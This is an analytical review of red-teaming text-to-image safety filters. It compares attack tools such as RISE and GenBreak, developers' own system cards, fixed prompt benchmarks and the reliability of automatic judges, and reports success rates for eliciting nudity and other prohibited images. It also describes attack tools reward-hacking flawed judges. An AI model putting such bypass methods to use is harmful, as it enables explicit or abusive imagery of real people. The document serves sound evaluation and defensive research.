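The surrogate has two prompt filters and an image filter, but R_bypass uses only their combined verdict. A prompt that one filter stops gets the same zero as a prompt that all three stop, so the reward doesn't reflect how close a prompt came to passing. The TBR combines the filters in the same way. Wang and colleagues also measure the share of prompts whose images score above 0.5 regardless of the filters. The gap between that share and the TBR shows how many harmful images the filters caught together, but not which filter caught them.

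Two hypothetical systems are each tested with 1,000 prompts that would all produce harmful images without filters. In the first, the prompt filters stop 850 and the image filter stops 50 of the remaining 150. In the second, the prompt filters stop 100 and the image filter stops 800 of the remaining 900. Each system lets 100 harmful images through, for a TBR of 10%.

If attackers then found a reliable way past the prompt filters, and the image filters kept catching the same proportions, the TBR would rise to about 67% on the first system but only about 11% on the second. Testers could report this difference with little extra work, because all three filters check every attempt in GenBreak's set-up, so a separate count for each requires no additional images.

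## Counting only human-confirmed violations on deployed systems

Wang and colleagues measured GenBreak's success rates with the same image classifiers they used to train it, on generators with filters they had added themselves. Kharlapenko and colleagues think a claim about a modern service needs better evidence. They would count an attack only if it works on the deployed system and people confirm that the image is an explicit violation. Testers should also write down what counts as a violation before they compare results.

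The RISE paper appeared as a preprint in September 2026. Its four authors all work for White Circle, a company that sells AI security. They set a demanding standard because looser ones had produced misleading results. When they reran older tools under their own protocol, success rates on DALL·E 3 fell to zero or nearly zero.

### From a written criterion to a human count

The researchers first write a strict criterion for each category of harm, based on its policy definition. A bare label such as "nudity" is too vague, because a tool can earn high scores with images that a lenient judge accepts but most people would not call explicit. They test each criterion in small pilot runs on their own generator, look for false alarms and reward hacking, and revise the wording. They then freeze the criterion before running the comparisons they report, because editing it after seeing the results might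 lead them, even unintentionally, to choose wording that favours their own tool.

Kharlapenko and colleagues say that the frozen criteria carried over from one service to another with "minor adjustments where stronger targets need extra attention", which could affect how the services compare. Human review only partly protects against this, because reviewers can reject an image that a loosened criterion let through but may never see one that a tightened criterion excluded.

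An automatic judge, Google's vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each image against the criterion from 0 to 1. The criterion includes intermediate grades, so a near miss scores higher than a harmless picture. RISE uses these scores to search automatically for prompts that lead to violations. For the main results, an image that scores at least 0.7 is only a candidate, and it counts as a violation only if people label it explicit.

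This keeps the signal that guides the tool separate from the measure of its success. GenBreak could raise its published rate by exploiting a flaw in its classifiers. RISE could also exploit a flaw in Gemini, but a person would still have to confirm that the resulting images were violations.

To choose the threshold and check the judge, some of the researchers labelled about 1,300 images from different services, categories and stages of the work. They used the three-way scale described earlier and counted only "explicit" images as violations. For nudity, they deliberately included many high-scoring images, so the share of violations in the sample isn't an estimate of any service's failure rate.

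Counting borderline images as failed attacks keeps the success rates conservative, because a company whose rules prohibit some of those images would find more violations in the same set.

The annotators had the three labels but no detailed rubric or examples, so their verdicts show that an image struck them as an explicit violation, not that it meets the written criterion. This makes the verdicts useful as an independent check, since people who followed the judge's criterion closely might repeat its mistakes. But the final count also depends partly on each annotator's own idea of "explicit", and their agreement on nudity was only moderate.

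### Results on four services

Each service received up to 2,500 image requests during the search. Three received up to 1,500 more in a final stage that used what had worked best. The table gives the success rates for nudity, first according to the judge and then after human review. Each prompt had the usual three tries.

| Service | Search stage: judge; people | Final stage: judge; people |
|---|---|---|
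| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11.84%; 5.16% | 24.44%; 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 10.28%; 5.72% | 15.80%; 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 2.32%; 1.52% | 5.06%; 3.27% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.10%; 40.1% | not run |

In the final stage, human review removed 45% of the successes counted by the judge on DALL·E 3, 40% on Nano Banana 2 and 35% on GPT-Image-2. On Leonardo.ai, in the search stage, it removed only 13%. No single correction factor would therefore convert a judge's rate into a human-confirmed one. Human review can also change how the services rank. In the search stage, DALL·E 3 had a higher success rate than Nano Banana 2 according to the judge, but a slightly lower one after human review.

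The human-confirmed images are strong evidence that all four services can fail, since one explicit image reaching the user is enough to show this. The percentages are less certain. At three images per prompt, the final stage covered about 500 prompts per service, so 3.27% on GPT-Image-2 amounts to roughly 16 successful prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but a standard 95% interval would be about 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2 and about 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3.

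Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if the prompts were independent. Many came from the same search, and another search might have found better or worse ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated the search stage several times on their own test generator. Three runs averaged a 4.75% success rate according to the judge, with a standard deviation of 0.41 percentage points. A run from a different batch, with the same tool and number of images, reached only 3.67%.

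The final-stage rates also exclude prompts tried earlier in the search. Including them would reduce the human-confirmed rate to about 8% for DALL·E 3 and 2% for GPT-Image-2. The final-stage rates are reasonable for an attacker who has already finished searching, but they understate the effort required of one who is just starting.

The deployed systems were real commercial services, but the researchers tested them only through their developer interfaces. They left out Midjourney because it has no public interface suitable for a controlled test, and they ran GPT-Image-2 on its default moderation setting, the stricter of the two available. Consumer apps built on the same models may behave differently. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that ChatGPT refused far more privacy prompts than the direct interface to DALL·E 3.

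Some press coverage missed this distinction. The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) attributes the 13% to ChatGPT, but the figure is for DALL·E 3, the oldest OpenAI model in the comparison, reached through the developer interface. *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, an article on the Swiss news site Watson, names three of the generators and then gives a figure of around 13% for the method. The human-confirmed rate for GPT-Image-2 was a quarter of that.

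### The October 2026 retest

After these experiments, Google and OpenAI released new image models, and White Circle tested two of them with the same tool. The news site EURweb, citing the outlet Startup Fortune, reports attack success rates of 20.7% for Google's Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 9.5% and 3.3% for the previous models. This suggests that attacks succeed more than twice as often on the newer models.

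People confirmed the older figures, but EURweb does not say whether they also confirmed the new ones. It reports that the researchers used criteria calibrated against human reviewers, which could describe either an automated judge's scores or a human count. Watson, citing Ars Technica, reports White Circle's view that both new models are much easier to get past than their predecessors, but gives no rates for the new models.

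The size of the increase depends on the answer:

| How White Circle counted the new successes | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| People confirmed them | 9.47% → 20.7% | 3.27% → 7.8% |
| Only the judge scored them | 15.80% → 20.7% | 5.06% → 7.8% |

If only the judge scored the new images, and people would have rejected the same share as before, the human-confirmed rates for the new models would be about 12% and 5%, so the newer models would still look weaker, but not twice as weak. If White Circle again used about 500 prompts per model, the increases in the bottom row would also be close to what chance alone could produce. The retest therefore gives some reason to think protection against this kind of attack got worse, but the claim that it became less than half as effective depends on people having confirmed the violations, and neither news report establishes that they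 did.

The cause is also unknown. According to Watson, White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers put more effort into capabilities than safeguards, but neither explanation has evidence yet. OpenAI says that the safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, with some additions. If so, a removed filter is unlikely to be the cause, but the new model may produce images that the existing filters handle less well.

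The difference could also come from the test, since a fresh search on each new model might have gone better than the original one. Running the old prompts unchanged on both generations of models would help separate these possibilities, because any difference would then come from the services or from the randomness of image generation. But RISE found those prompts by attacking the older models, so they might understate the weaknesses of the newer ones.

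The OpenAI result covers only one of the two models released with Images 2.5. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* describes Flare as the version for fast, high-volume work and Sunburst as the one for precision and detail. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, so the retested model was the company's newest for less than two months.

### The researchers' interests and the limits of their evidence

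White Circle has a commercial interest in how people view these results. Infobae reports that White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, objects to AI companies testing their own products, publishing their own results and setting their own standards. He wants governments to require independent evaluations, which could bring business to companies like his. He may still be right, and developers have an equally obvious interest in reporting low failure rates, but White Circle's figures need outside checking as much as the developers' do.

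The researchers deserve credit for choosing a human-confirmed count, since human review nearly halved the 24.44% they could have led with for DALL·E 3. But the strict standard also helps them, because it makes the older tools look ineffective and RISE look much better by comparison. The team built RISE, wrote the criteria, reran the competing tools and labelled the images, so it made the important judgements about both RISE and its competitors.

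Annotators from the author team may have leaned towards "explicit" when they recognised an image from their own tool. Kharlapenko and colleagues had three or four people label many of the images independently, which reduces the influence of any one person but not of a bias they all share. When describing the labelling, they don't mention hiding which tool or service had produced an image. Labels from outside annotators who didn't know the source of each image would have been much better evidence, particularly for GPT-Image-2, where changing the verdict on a handful of images would noticeably alter the rate.

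Other researchers will be able to check only part of the work. White Circle plans to release the code, its test generator and the judge's criteria for nudity, graphic violence and self-injury. It will withhold the prompts, the unsafe images and whatever the search discovered. This is sensible, but it means nobody else can relabel the images and recalculate the human-confirmed rates. Others could run a new search, but the companies may have changed their filters by then, so a lower rate could mean either that the original figure was too high or that the service had improved.

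The companies have not settled the matter either. Infobae reports that White Circle shared its results with some AI labs through mutual contacts. According to Watson, neither OpenAI nor Google initially responded to Ars Technica's questions about the findings.

The main comparison also covers only female nudity. Kharlapenko and colleagues chose it because all the services prohibit it and annotators agree about it more often than about the other categories the team tried. These are good reasons to use it for comparing tools, but they don't make it representative of a service's overall safety. On GPT-Image-2, the estimated success rate was higher for each of the other four categories than for nudity.

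### Why these rates are not an ordinary user's risk

Like OpenAI's failure rates on difficult prompts, these percentages do not describe ordinary use, as EURweb points out. The 13.33% for DALL·E 3 applies to prompts that a tool generated to elicit nudity after learning from hundreds of earlier prompts. To estimate how many explicit images a service produces in practice, a researcher would need to know how many people try to get them, what they type and how often they succeed, and RISE measures none of these.

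The rates also don't set an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve. If each prompt independently has a 3.27% chance of success, an attacker who submits 100 prompts has about a 96% chance of getting at least one explicit image. A service with a low rate per prompt may therefore offer little protection against someone who can keep trying, unless the company notices the repeated attempts and stops them.

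Many people who misuse image generators are probably less determined than that. Infobae describes a Google study, published in July, of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom. Of those who admitted making nudes with AI, 20% said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology. Safeguards that stop simple requests might deter many of these people even if RISE can get past them. A test of direct, unsophisticated requests would measure this protection better than a persistent automatic search does.

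The results are also only indirect evidence about sexualised deepfakes of real people, a danger EURweb raises in its coverage. RISE submits written prompts, whereas someone making a deepfake may upload a photograph and ask the system to edit it. A service could block nearly all written requests for nudity and still fail to protect the person in an uploaded picture, or the reverse. EURweb adds that the study documented no victims.

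## Fixed prompt sets, developers' own tests and outside checks

An automatic search such as RISE sends different prompts to each service, so part of the gap between two services' rates may come from how well each search went. A fixed list of prompts gives every service the same requests, can cover many kinds of harm at once, and lets other people repeat the test on a later version. OpenAI uses fixed lists for its own published tests, while some outside groups check services with a single plain request or with expert human testers.

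### A benchmark of 6,432 risky prompts

In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the usage policies of seven image services and technology companies to list six categories of risk (pornography, violence, disturbing images, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content) with 14 subcategories. They collected 12,251 prompts, used the language model GPT-4o to make each prompt's intended content clearer, and removed near-duplicates. They then generated images with two open models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and discarded prompts whose images lacked the intended content, which left 6,432 prompts.

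The last step addresses a weakness of older lists, in which many prompts are so vague that getting a harmful picture depends largely on luck. About 74% of the images generated from the new prompts were risky, compared with 32% to 55% for five earlier sets. People also wrote down what made the images risky, and an automatic judge checks for those elements. A prompt succeeds if the judge flags at least one of two images.

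Zhang and colleagues ran the prompts on eight open models without adding any filters:

| Model | Success rate, average of 14 subcategories | Success rate, explicit pornography |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0% | 97.6% |
| PixArt-alpha | 77.4% | 20.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| FLUX | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| CogView4 | 88.1% | 76.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 88.8% | 97.4% |
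| HiDream | 90.3% | 78.1% |

The researchers conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier, probably because they follow complicated instructions better. This is plausible, but Stable Diffusion 3 has the highest average partly because the researchers kept prompts that worked on it. HiDream and Janus-Pro also have high averages, even though they weren't used to select prompts, so selection can't explain the whole pattern.

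PixArt-alpha shows the value of testing several kinds of unsafe content. Its low rate of producing explicit pornography suggests that its developers trained it to avoid such images, but more than 90% of the prompts about weapons, blood and terrifying scenes produced unsafe images. A test limited to nudity, like the main RISE comparison, would have made this model look by far the safest of the eight.

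### Known prompts and new ones

The same researchers then added filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Filter | Success rate, average of 14 subcategories |
|---|---|
| None | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% |
| Text classifier | 24.7% |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% |
| Image classifier for other offensive content | 51.0% |
| All four together | 8.9% |

(The paper prints 17.0% for the text classifier, but its 14 subcategory rates average 24.7%. The printed averages for the other filters are consistent with their subcategory rates.)

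Zhang and colleagues infer that risky prompts are easier to recognise than risky images. Their benchmark favours that result because they had rewritten the prompts to state the intended content clearly, and they wrote the keyword list to fit the benchmark's categories. The keyword filter would probably do worse if it used a company's list instead, or if it were tested on someone else's prompts.

The keyword filter also did much worse when the researchers used the benchmark's prompts as starting points for five automatic attacks. One attack, MMA-Diffusion, often got past the keyword filter in several categories, but the text classifier easily caught its prompts. Attacks that use a language model to write the prompts were better at getting past the text classifier. A developer who chose a filter from the table alone would have picked the keyword filter without learning how easily an attacker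 could get past it.

The main objection to fixed prompt lists is that they don't adapt. Once a list is public, a developer can block its prompts or train a filter on them without fixing the underlying weakness, which raises the system's score more than it improves its safety.

One argument for fixed lists is that the results of an adaptive search depend on the search tool as well as the system being tested. On the same filtered generator, GenBreak's toxic bypass rate for nudity was more than ten times that of any older tool, so the gap came from the tools and how the researchers ran them. A fixed list removes that source of variation, which makes it better for checking whether a new release is worse than the last one on known problems.

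### OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards

Keeping a list of test prompts private prevents outsiders from tuning a system to it, though the developer still can. OpenAI does not publish the prompts behind its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. Its April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes an automated test with prompts that OpenAI wrote to produce violations in every category it tracks. An automatic grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the image broke its policy.

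The company generated images even for requests that a filter would have stopped, so it could measure each layer separately. It tested both the standard mode and the thinking mode:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations, according to the grader | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of violations the image filter caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of violations the prompt filter caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
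| Share of violations either filter caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations both filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two modes have almost the same final failure rate. OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures, so it draws far fewer violations, but the filters miss a larger share of them, perhaps because they are less obvious. If someone got the thinking mode to draw violations as often as the standard mode does, and the filters still missed one in eight, its failure rate would rise to almost 3%.

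OpenAI's headline figure is "safe output", the share of images that were either harmless or caught by a filter. The standard mode scored 99.1%, but it would have scored 78% with no filters, because 78% of its images were harmless.

The OpenAI card for Images 2.5, published in September, gives less detail about the filters but more about each kind of harm. It compares the new models with Images 2.0 and gives the older model's failure rate as 1.64%, nearly twice the April figure. OpenAI does not explain the difference, which could come from new prompts, a different grader or changes to the service. Failure rates from different cards are therefore not directly comparable. Both versions of Images 2.5 have lower failure rates than the September figure for Images 2.0, but higher ones than the April figure.

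Comparisons within the September card are fairer because all the models received the same prompts. Overall failure rates were 1.09% for the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, 1.41% for Flare and 1.64% for Images 2.0. But OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images, overall or in any category, was statistically significant.

OpenAI's percentages appear to come from small sets of prompts. It does not state how many sexual prompts it used, but all its percentages for that category fit a list of 193. If that is the size, Sunburst's failure rate of 0.52% represents one unsafe image, and the 2.07% for Images 2.0 represents four. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If Images 2.0 also failed on the prompt that Sunburst failed on, the models differ on only three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour, and chance alone would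 produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time. For extremism, the percentages fit a list of 39 prompts, and Sunburst's failure rate of 0.00% on a list that short is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

OpenAI acknowledges that the automatic labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to these prompts and configurations. It does not report in either card how often people agree with the grader, what an adaptive attacker could achieve, or any test of image safety by an outside group.

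The April card does describe a check by a human expert, but for dangerous information rather than offensive pictures. OpenAI asked for images, such as infographics, that might help a novice make dangerous substances, and a bioweapons expert reviewed them. In a limited number of cases, the expert judged the information accurate enough to be potentially useful. OpenAI then added a policy for such images and tested its filter on 772 examples. It says precision and recall were comparable to those of its text filters, but gives no figures.

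### Why a safety score needs a false-refusal score

OpenAI's cards also lack a *false-refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Safe output doesn't measure this, because a harmless picture counts as safe whether the user receives it or a filter blocks it.

Suppose a filter gives every request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. At one setting, it misses 4% of harmful requests and blocks 3% of harmless ones. The developer lowers the threshold, and the filter now misses 1% of harmful requests but blocks 20% of harmless ones. This change has only made the filter stricter, because a better filter would lower one rate without raising the other. Counting only the missed requests would make the filter look four times as good.

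The benchmark by Cheng and colleagues includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, which test whether a filter can tell real violations from superficial resemblances. The refusal rate on these requests overstates how often a filter refuses ordinary users, so a tester who wants to estimate that also needs a sample of everyday requests.

T2I-RiskyPrompt contains only risky prompts, so it can't measure false refusals either. Its keyword filter might have blocked so many of them by banning words that people often use innocently.

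When developers alter the generator itself, the side effect may be worse pictures instead of refusals, which a count of refusals would miss. Zhang and colleagues tested nine such defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured image quality alongside safety. MACE, a method that retrains a model to forget unwanted concepts, was among the most effective in nearly every category. But in the tests on pornographic, violent, disturbing and illegal content, it also lowered the score for how well pictures matched their prompts from 30.97 to 25.08. TRCE, a similar method, kept that score at 30.48.

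### Plain requests

An outside tester can learn a lot from a single request if it succeeds. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics examined image-editing models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and host small apps, called Spaces, that run them. The researchers gave each model behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and the same undisguised request to undress the person. Seven of the nine models complied.

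The tester's skill doesn't matter here, because anyone could have typed the request. But each model received only one request, so the result is weaker evidence about the two that did not comply. They might have complied with different wording or on another attempt. AI Forensics later built a prototype that runs this kind of check automatically on Spaces, so a hosting platform could repeat it at scale.

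The researchers also collected some evidence of what people actually ask for, which RISE lacks. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, they set up decoy Spaces that recorded requests without generating images, and received more than 1,000 prompts and uploaded pictures in seven days. AI Forensics found that 73% of the requests were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. People who try an unfamiliar image editor on Hugging Face may want different things from most ChatGPT users, so the percentage doesn't carry over to other services. It does suggest that for some image-editing apps, a plain request to undress someone is closer to normal use than to an unusual attack.

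### Expert testers

Plain requests are less informative about services that already block them. In June 2026, Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, reported a problem that was harder to anticipate. A slightly altered version of a widely shared instruction led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures, according to IBTimes UK's _OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images_. The instruction did not ask for such content, and Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called it innocent-looking.

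A fixed list would probably not have contained this prompt, because little in its wording is suspicious. But Mindgard's finding, as reported, does not include the number of attempts. It shows that ChatGPT could fail in this way, but not how often it would or how much work it took to discover the problem.

Blocking a prompt may not fix the weakness it exposed. Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and at first received an automated reply. The researchers believe OpenAI later tried to block the prompt, but they could get around the restriction with minor changes. OpenAI added further safeguards after the BBC contacted it. In Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a reprint of the BBC's report, the researchers say small changes still produced concerning images. If a tester had added only the original prompt to a fixed list, the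 system might have passed while the weakness remained.

### How instructions shape what testers find

What experts look for also depends on their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the tester to decide what counted.

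To measure the effect, they took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had a language model adapt them to different kinds of harm, some described more specifically than others. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker then used each set to produce 100 attacks on each of five language models, and an automatic judge scored the replies. After some technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

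| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples; without | 21.7%; 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm; without | 15.1%; 18.7% |
| Short; medium; long | 18.0%; 14.9%; 19.2% |

Feffer and colleagues estimate that an attack's odds of success depended almost as much on the kind of harm named in the instructions as on the model under attack. More specific instructions did not always help. On GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general, but only about 5% of the time when they named a narrower type. Testers may therefore find few problems of one kind because nobody told them to look for it, or because they were told to target the harms the system guards against best.

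These results are only suggestive for image generators. The targets produced text, and the attacker was a language model, which, unlike a person, may become more cautious when given a definition of harm. The effects of examples and definitions are also uncertain because the original five sets of instructions differed in other ways too. Still, a red-teaming report is hard to interpret without the instructions used. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers who can't publish the wording at least describe its main features.

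### Testing for images that are illegal to create

Child sexual abuse material is the most serious category of prohibited images and also the hardest to test. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing it is already illegal in the UK, even when AI generates it. A tester who got a generator to produce such an image could therefore commit an offence. Asking for a drawing instead of a photograph would not necessarily avoid this, since Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that UK law also covers some images that do not look like photographs.

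Few results have therefore been published. T2I-RiskyPrompt has no subcategory for this material. OpenAI says it runs several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but neither of its cards gives the results. AI Forensics could measure demand without producing any images, and reports that 6.7% of the requests targeted a minor. Its decoys did not test whether any generator would have complied.

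The UK government argued in a policy paper that without testing, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail. In November 2025 it proposed a scheme of "authorised testers". The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the scheme would let technology companies and child safety charities check models before release. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets ministers create the scheme through regulations. These can provide a legal defence for people the Secretary of State authorises to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. They can also set conditions and fees, and penalties for breaches.

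That power came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has this defence only if ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The official text lists that offence as not yet in force.

The testing defence could also matter for images of adults, because the offences it can cover include extreme pornography and the creation of fake intimate images. AI Forensics used an AI-generated person, but a UK tester who uploaded a photograph of a real person without consent might face legal risk.

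Authorisation would not solve every problem. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports plans for an expert group to keep the material secure, prevent leaks and support testers, who may find the work distressing. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale said that some of the images he obtained from ChatGPT, all of AI-generated adults, left him in tears. Because this work must be kept secret, other researchers could not check the count by relabelling the images, as with RISE.

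## Whether automatic judges recognise real violations

Nearly every success rate in this field depends on an automatic judge, but testers don't always check the judge against people. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked their own judge and several that earlier tools had used. The older judges did badly on images from the stricter commercial services. The researchers' own judge did better, though about a third of the images it flagged on DALL·E 3 and GPT-Image-2 were not explicit violations.

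### Judges compared with people

The table gives each judge's precision and recall for nudity, in that order. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the researchers' own written criterion and threshold of 0.7, and the other judges used thresholds from earlier papers. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector, CLIP-NSFW is a small classifier for sexual images, and InternVL2 is an open vision-language model.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 | Leonardo.ai |
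|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67%; 70% | 68%; 71% | 56%; 91% | 87%; 76% |
| NudeNet | 67%; 8% | 71%; 24% | 17%; 5% | 88%; 55% |
| InternVL2 | 35%; 79% | 33%; 95% | 29%; 95% | 70%; 83% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25%; 11% | 63%; 57% | 28%; 77% | 70%; 95% |
| *Violations in the sample* | 53 of 189 | 21 of 64 | 22 of 87 | 137 of 258 |

NudeNet has the same precision as Gemini on DALL·E 3, but judging by the percentages, it flagged only about six images. Four of these were violations, and it missed the other 49 violations. On Nano Banana 2, it found one of 22 violations.

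InternVL2, by contrast, flagged too many images. It found 20 of the 21 violations on GPT-Image-2, but it must have flagged about 60 of the 64 images. Flagging all 64 would have given the same precision, 33%, so its verdicts here were almost no help in telling violations from acceptable images. One of the detectors from ART's evaluation must also have flagged practically everything, since it had 100% recall on all four services and its precision was within a percentage point of the share of violations in each sample.

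The older judges did much better on Leonardo.ai, by far the most permissive of the four services. CLIP-NSFW was about as good as Gemini there, with higher recall and lower precision. This is probably because a permissive generator produces many obvious violations, while a search on a strict one finds mostly near misses, which are harder to classify. Much of the older research used permissive open models, so a judge that fails on GPT-Image-2 may have been adequate for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

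*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) also found large differences between judges. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and a moderation API on 89.2%. Overall agreement doesn't show whether a judge mostly misses violations, which would understate a success rate, or mostly raises false alarms, which would overstate it.

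Zhang and colleagues also report their judge's accuracy as a single number. A small vision-language model classified 91.8% of the images correctly when given T2I-RiskyPrompt's written descriptions of what makes each image risky, and 71.0% when given only a general definition of the category. For illegal trade, the descriptions raised its accuracy from 2.4% to 86.0%. Two older classifiers averaged 47.9% and 17.1%, mostly because each covers only some kinds of harm. The one for sexual content recognised 97.8% of explicit pornography but 2.2% of bloody images.

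These figures appear to come only from images that really were risky, so they would measure recall, even though they are called something else. A judge that answered "yes" every time would score 100%. Telling a model exactly what to look for could also make it more likely to report a violation in a harmless picture, and only a test on harmless pictures would show whether this happens.

### Gemini's advantages in the comparison

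The comparison by Kharlapenko and colleagues favours Gemini because they wrote the criterion for it and chose its threshold using human labels, while the older detectors kept the settings from other papers. A fairer test would tune every judge on one set of labelled images and compare them on another.

The results depend heavily on the threshold. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 images, also with 53 violations, Gemini had 59% precision and 77% recall at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.8, its precision was 100% but its recall was only 9%, close to NudeNet's 8%. A researcher who picked 0.8 without checking other thresholds would have concluded that Gemini was nearly useless on DALL·E 3.

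The selection of images also probably makes Gemini's recall look higher in the table than it would be on a complete run. For the main nudity set, Kharlapenko and colleagues sorted images by Gemini's own score and took extra ones from the top group. Suppose a run produces 1,000 images above the threshold and 9,000 below it, and people label 100 from each group. If they find 70 violations in the high-scoring sample and 2 in the other, recall in the labelled sample is 70 out of 72, or 97%. But the full run would contain about 700 violations above the threshold and 180 below it, so the judge's real recall would be about 80%. The paper's percentages match simple counts of the labelled images, which suggests that they were not corrected for this.

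This problem affects Gemini's precision less, because that precision depends only on the high-scoring images. The extra violations in the sample probably make the other judges' precision look better than it would be on a complete run.

The samples are also small. Gemini found 15 of the 21 violations on GPT-Image-2, which gives a standard 95% interval for its recall of about 50% to 86%. CLIP-NSFW found 12 of the 21, which is too close to show that Gemini is better on that service. The evidence that NudeNet misses most violations on DALL·E 3 is much stronger, because the top of the interval for its recall is 18%.

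Models other than Gemini can also recognise violations. On 582 labelled images, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini did about as well at the same threshold. Six other judges agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on between 75% and 84% of the images. Kharlapenko and colleagues offer this as evidence that the criterion does not depend on one particular model. It is some evidence, but a judge that flagged nothing would have agreed with Gemini on about 55% of the images.

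Some capable models were unusable as judges because they refused too many images. Of the 582 images, GPT-4.1 refused 242, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. If a judge tends to refuse the most explicit images, leaving out its refusals removes the violations that the test is meant to count.

In *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether written replies from models that accept images were unsafe, and matched the majority of three human annotators on 344 of 375 replies. Testers can't assume that a judge validated on written replies will also work on generated images.

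### Why rare violations ruin a judge

A judge's precision falls as violations become rarer, so its verdicts can hide most of the difference in safety between two services. Suppose a judge flags 70% of violations and 2% of harmless images. On a service where 50 of 1,000 images are violations, it flags 35 violations and 19 harmless images, which gives a flag rate of 5.4% and a precision of 65%. On a service where only 5 of 1,000 are violations, it flags about 23 images, three or four of them violations, which gives a flag rate of 2.3% and a precision of 15%. The second service produces a tenth as many violations, but the judge's flag rates make it look only a little more than twice as safe.

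The judge of written replies shows the same effect with real error rates. Its precision was 95% on a set of replies of which people had labelled 64% unsafe. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the safe replies and missed 7.9% of the unsafe ones. If only 5 in 1,000 replies were unsafe, the same error rates would give about 93 flags per 1,000 replies and a precision of 5%.

A violation rate of five in 1,000 is realistic for a strict image service. During RISE's search stage on GPT-Image-2, people confirmed violations from about 13 prompts across 2,500 image requests. At that rate, a judge that catches 70% of violations can wrongly flag at most about 0.35% of harmless images if at least half of its flags are to be correct.

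Gemini seems to have raised few false alarms in that run. It flagged images from about 19 prompts, and people rejected the flags for six or seven of them, a false alarm on roughly 0.3% of requests. The rate per image would be higher, because many requests probably returned no image and so couldn't cause a false alarm. In the labelled sample from the same service, Gemini wrongly flagged 7 of 43 images, or 16%. That sample probably contained far more near misses than an ordinary run, so 16% isn't a good estimate of the judge's general error rate.

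### When the judge supplies the reward

A judge's mistakes do more harm when a tool trains on them. In the example with five violations, about 20 of the 23 flagged images are harmless. A tool that treats every flag as a success would get about 85% of its reward from false alarms and would learn to produce more of them.

Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this in CRT (the curiosity-driven method) and in FGPI and RPG-RT, which have published success rates of 85.71% and 31.33% against DALL·E 3. They trained each tool with a reward from its original paper or a similar one, then had Gemini score the same outputs.

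| Tool and system tested | Success according to the tool's judge | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| CRT, researchers' own generator | 100% | 0.0% |
| FGPI, researchers' own generator | 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) | 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) |
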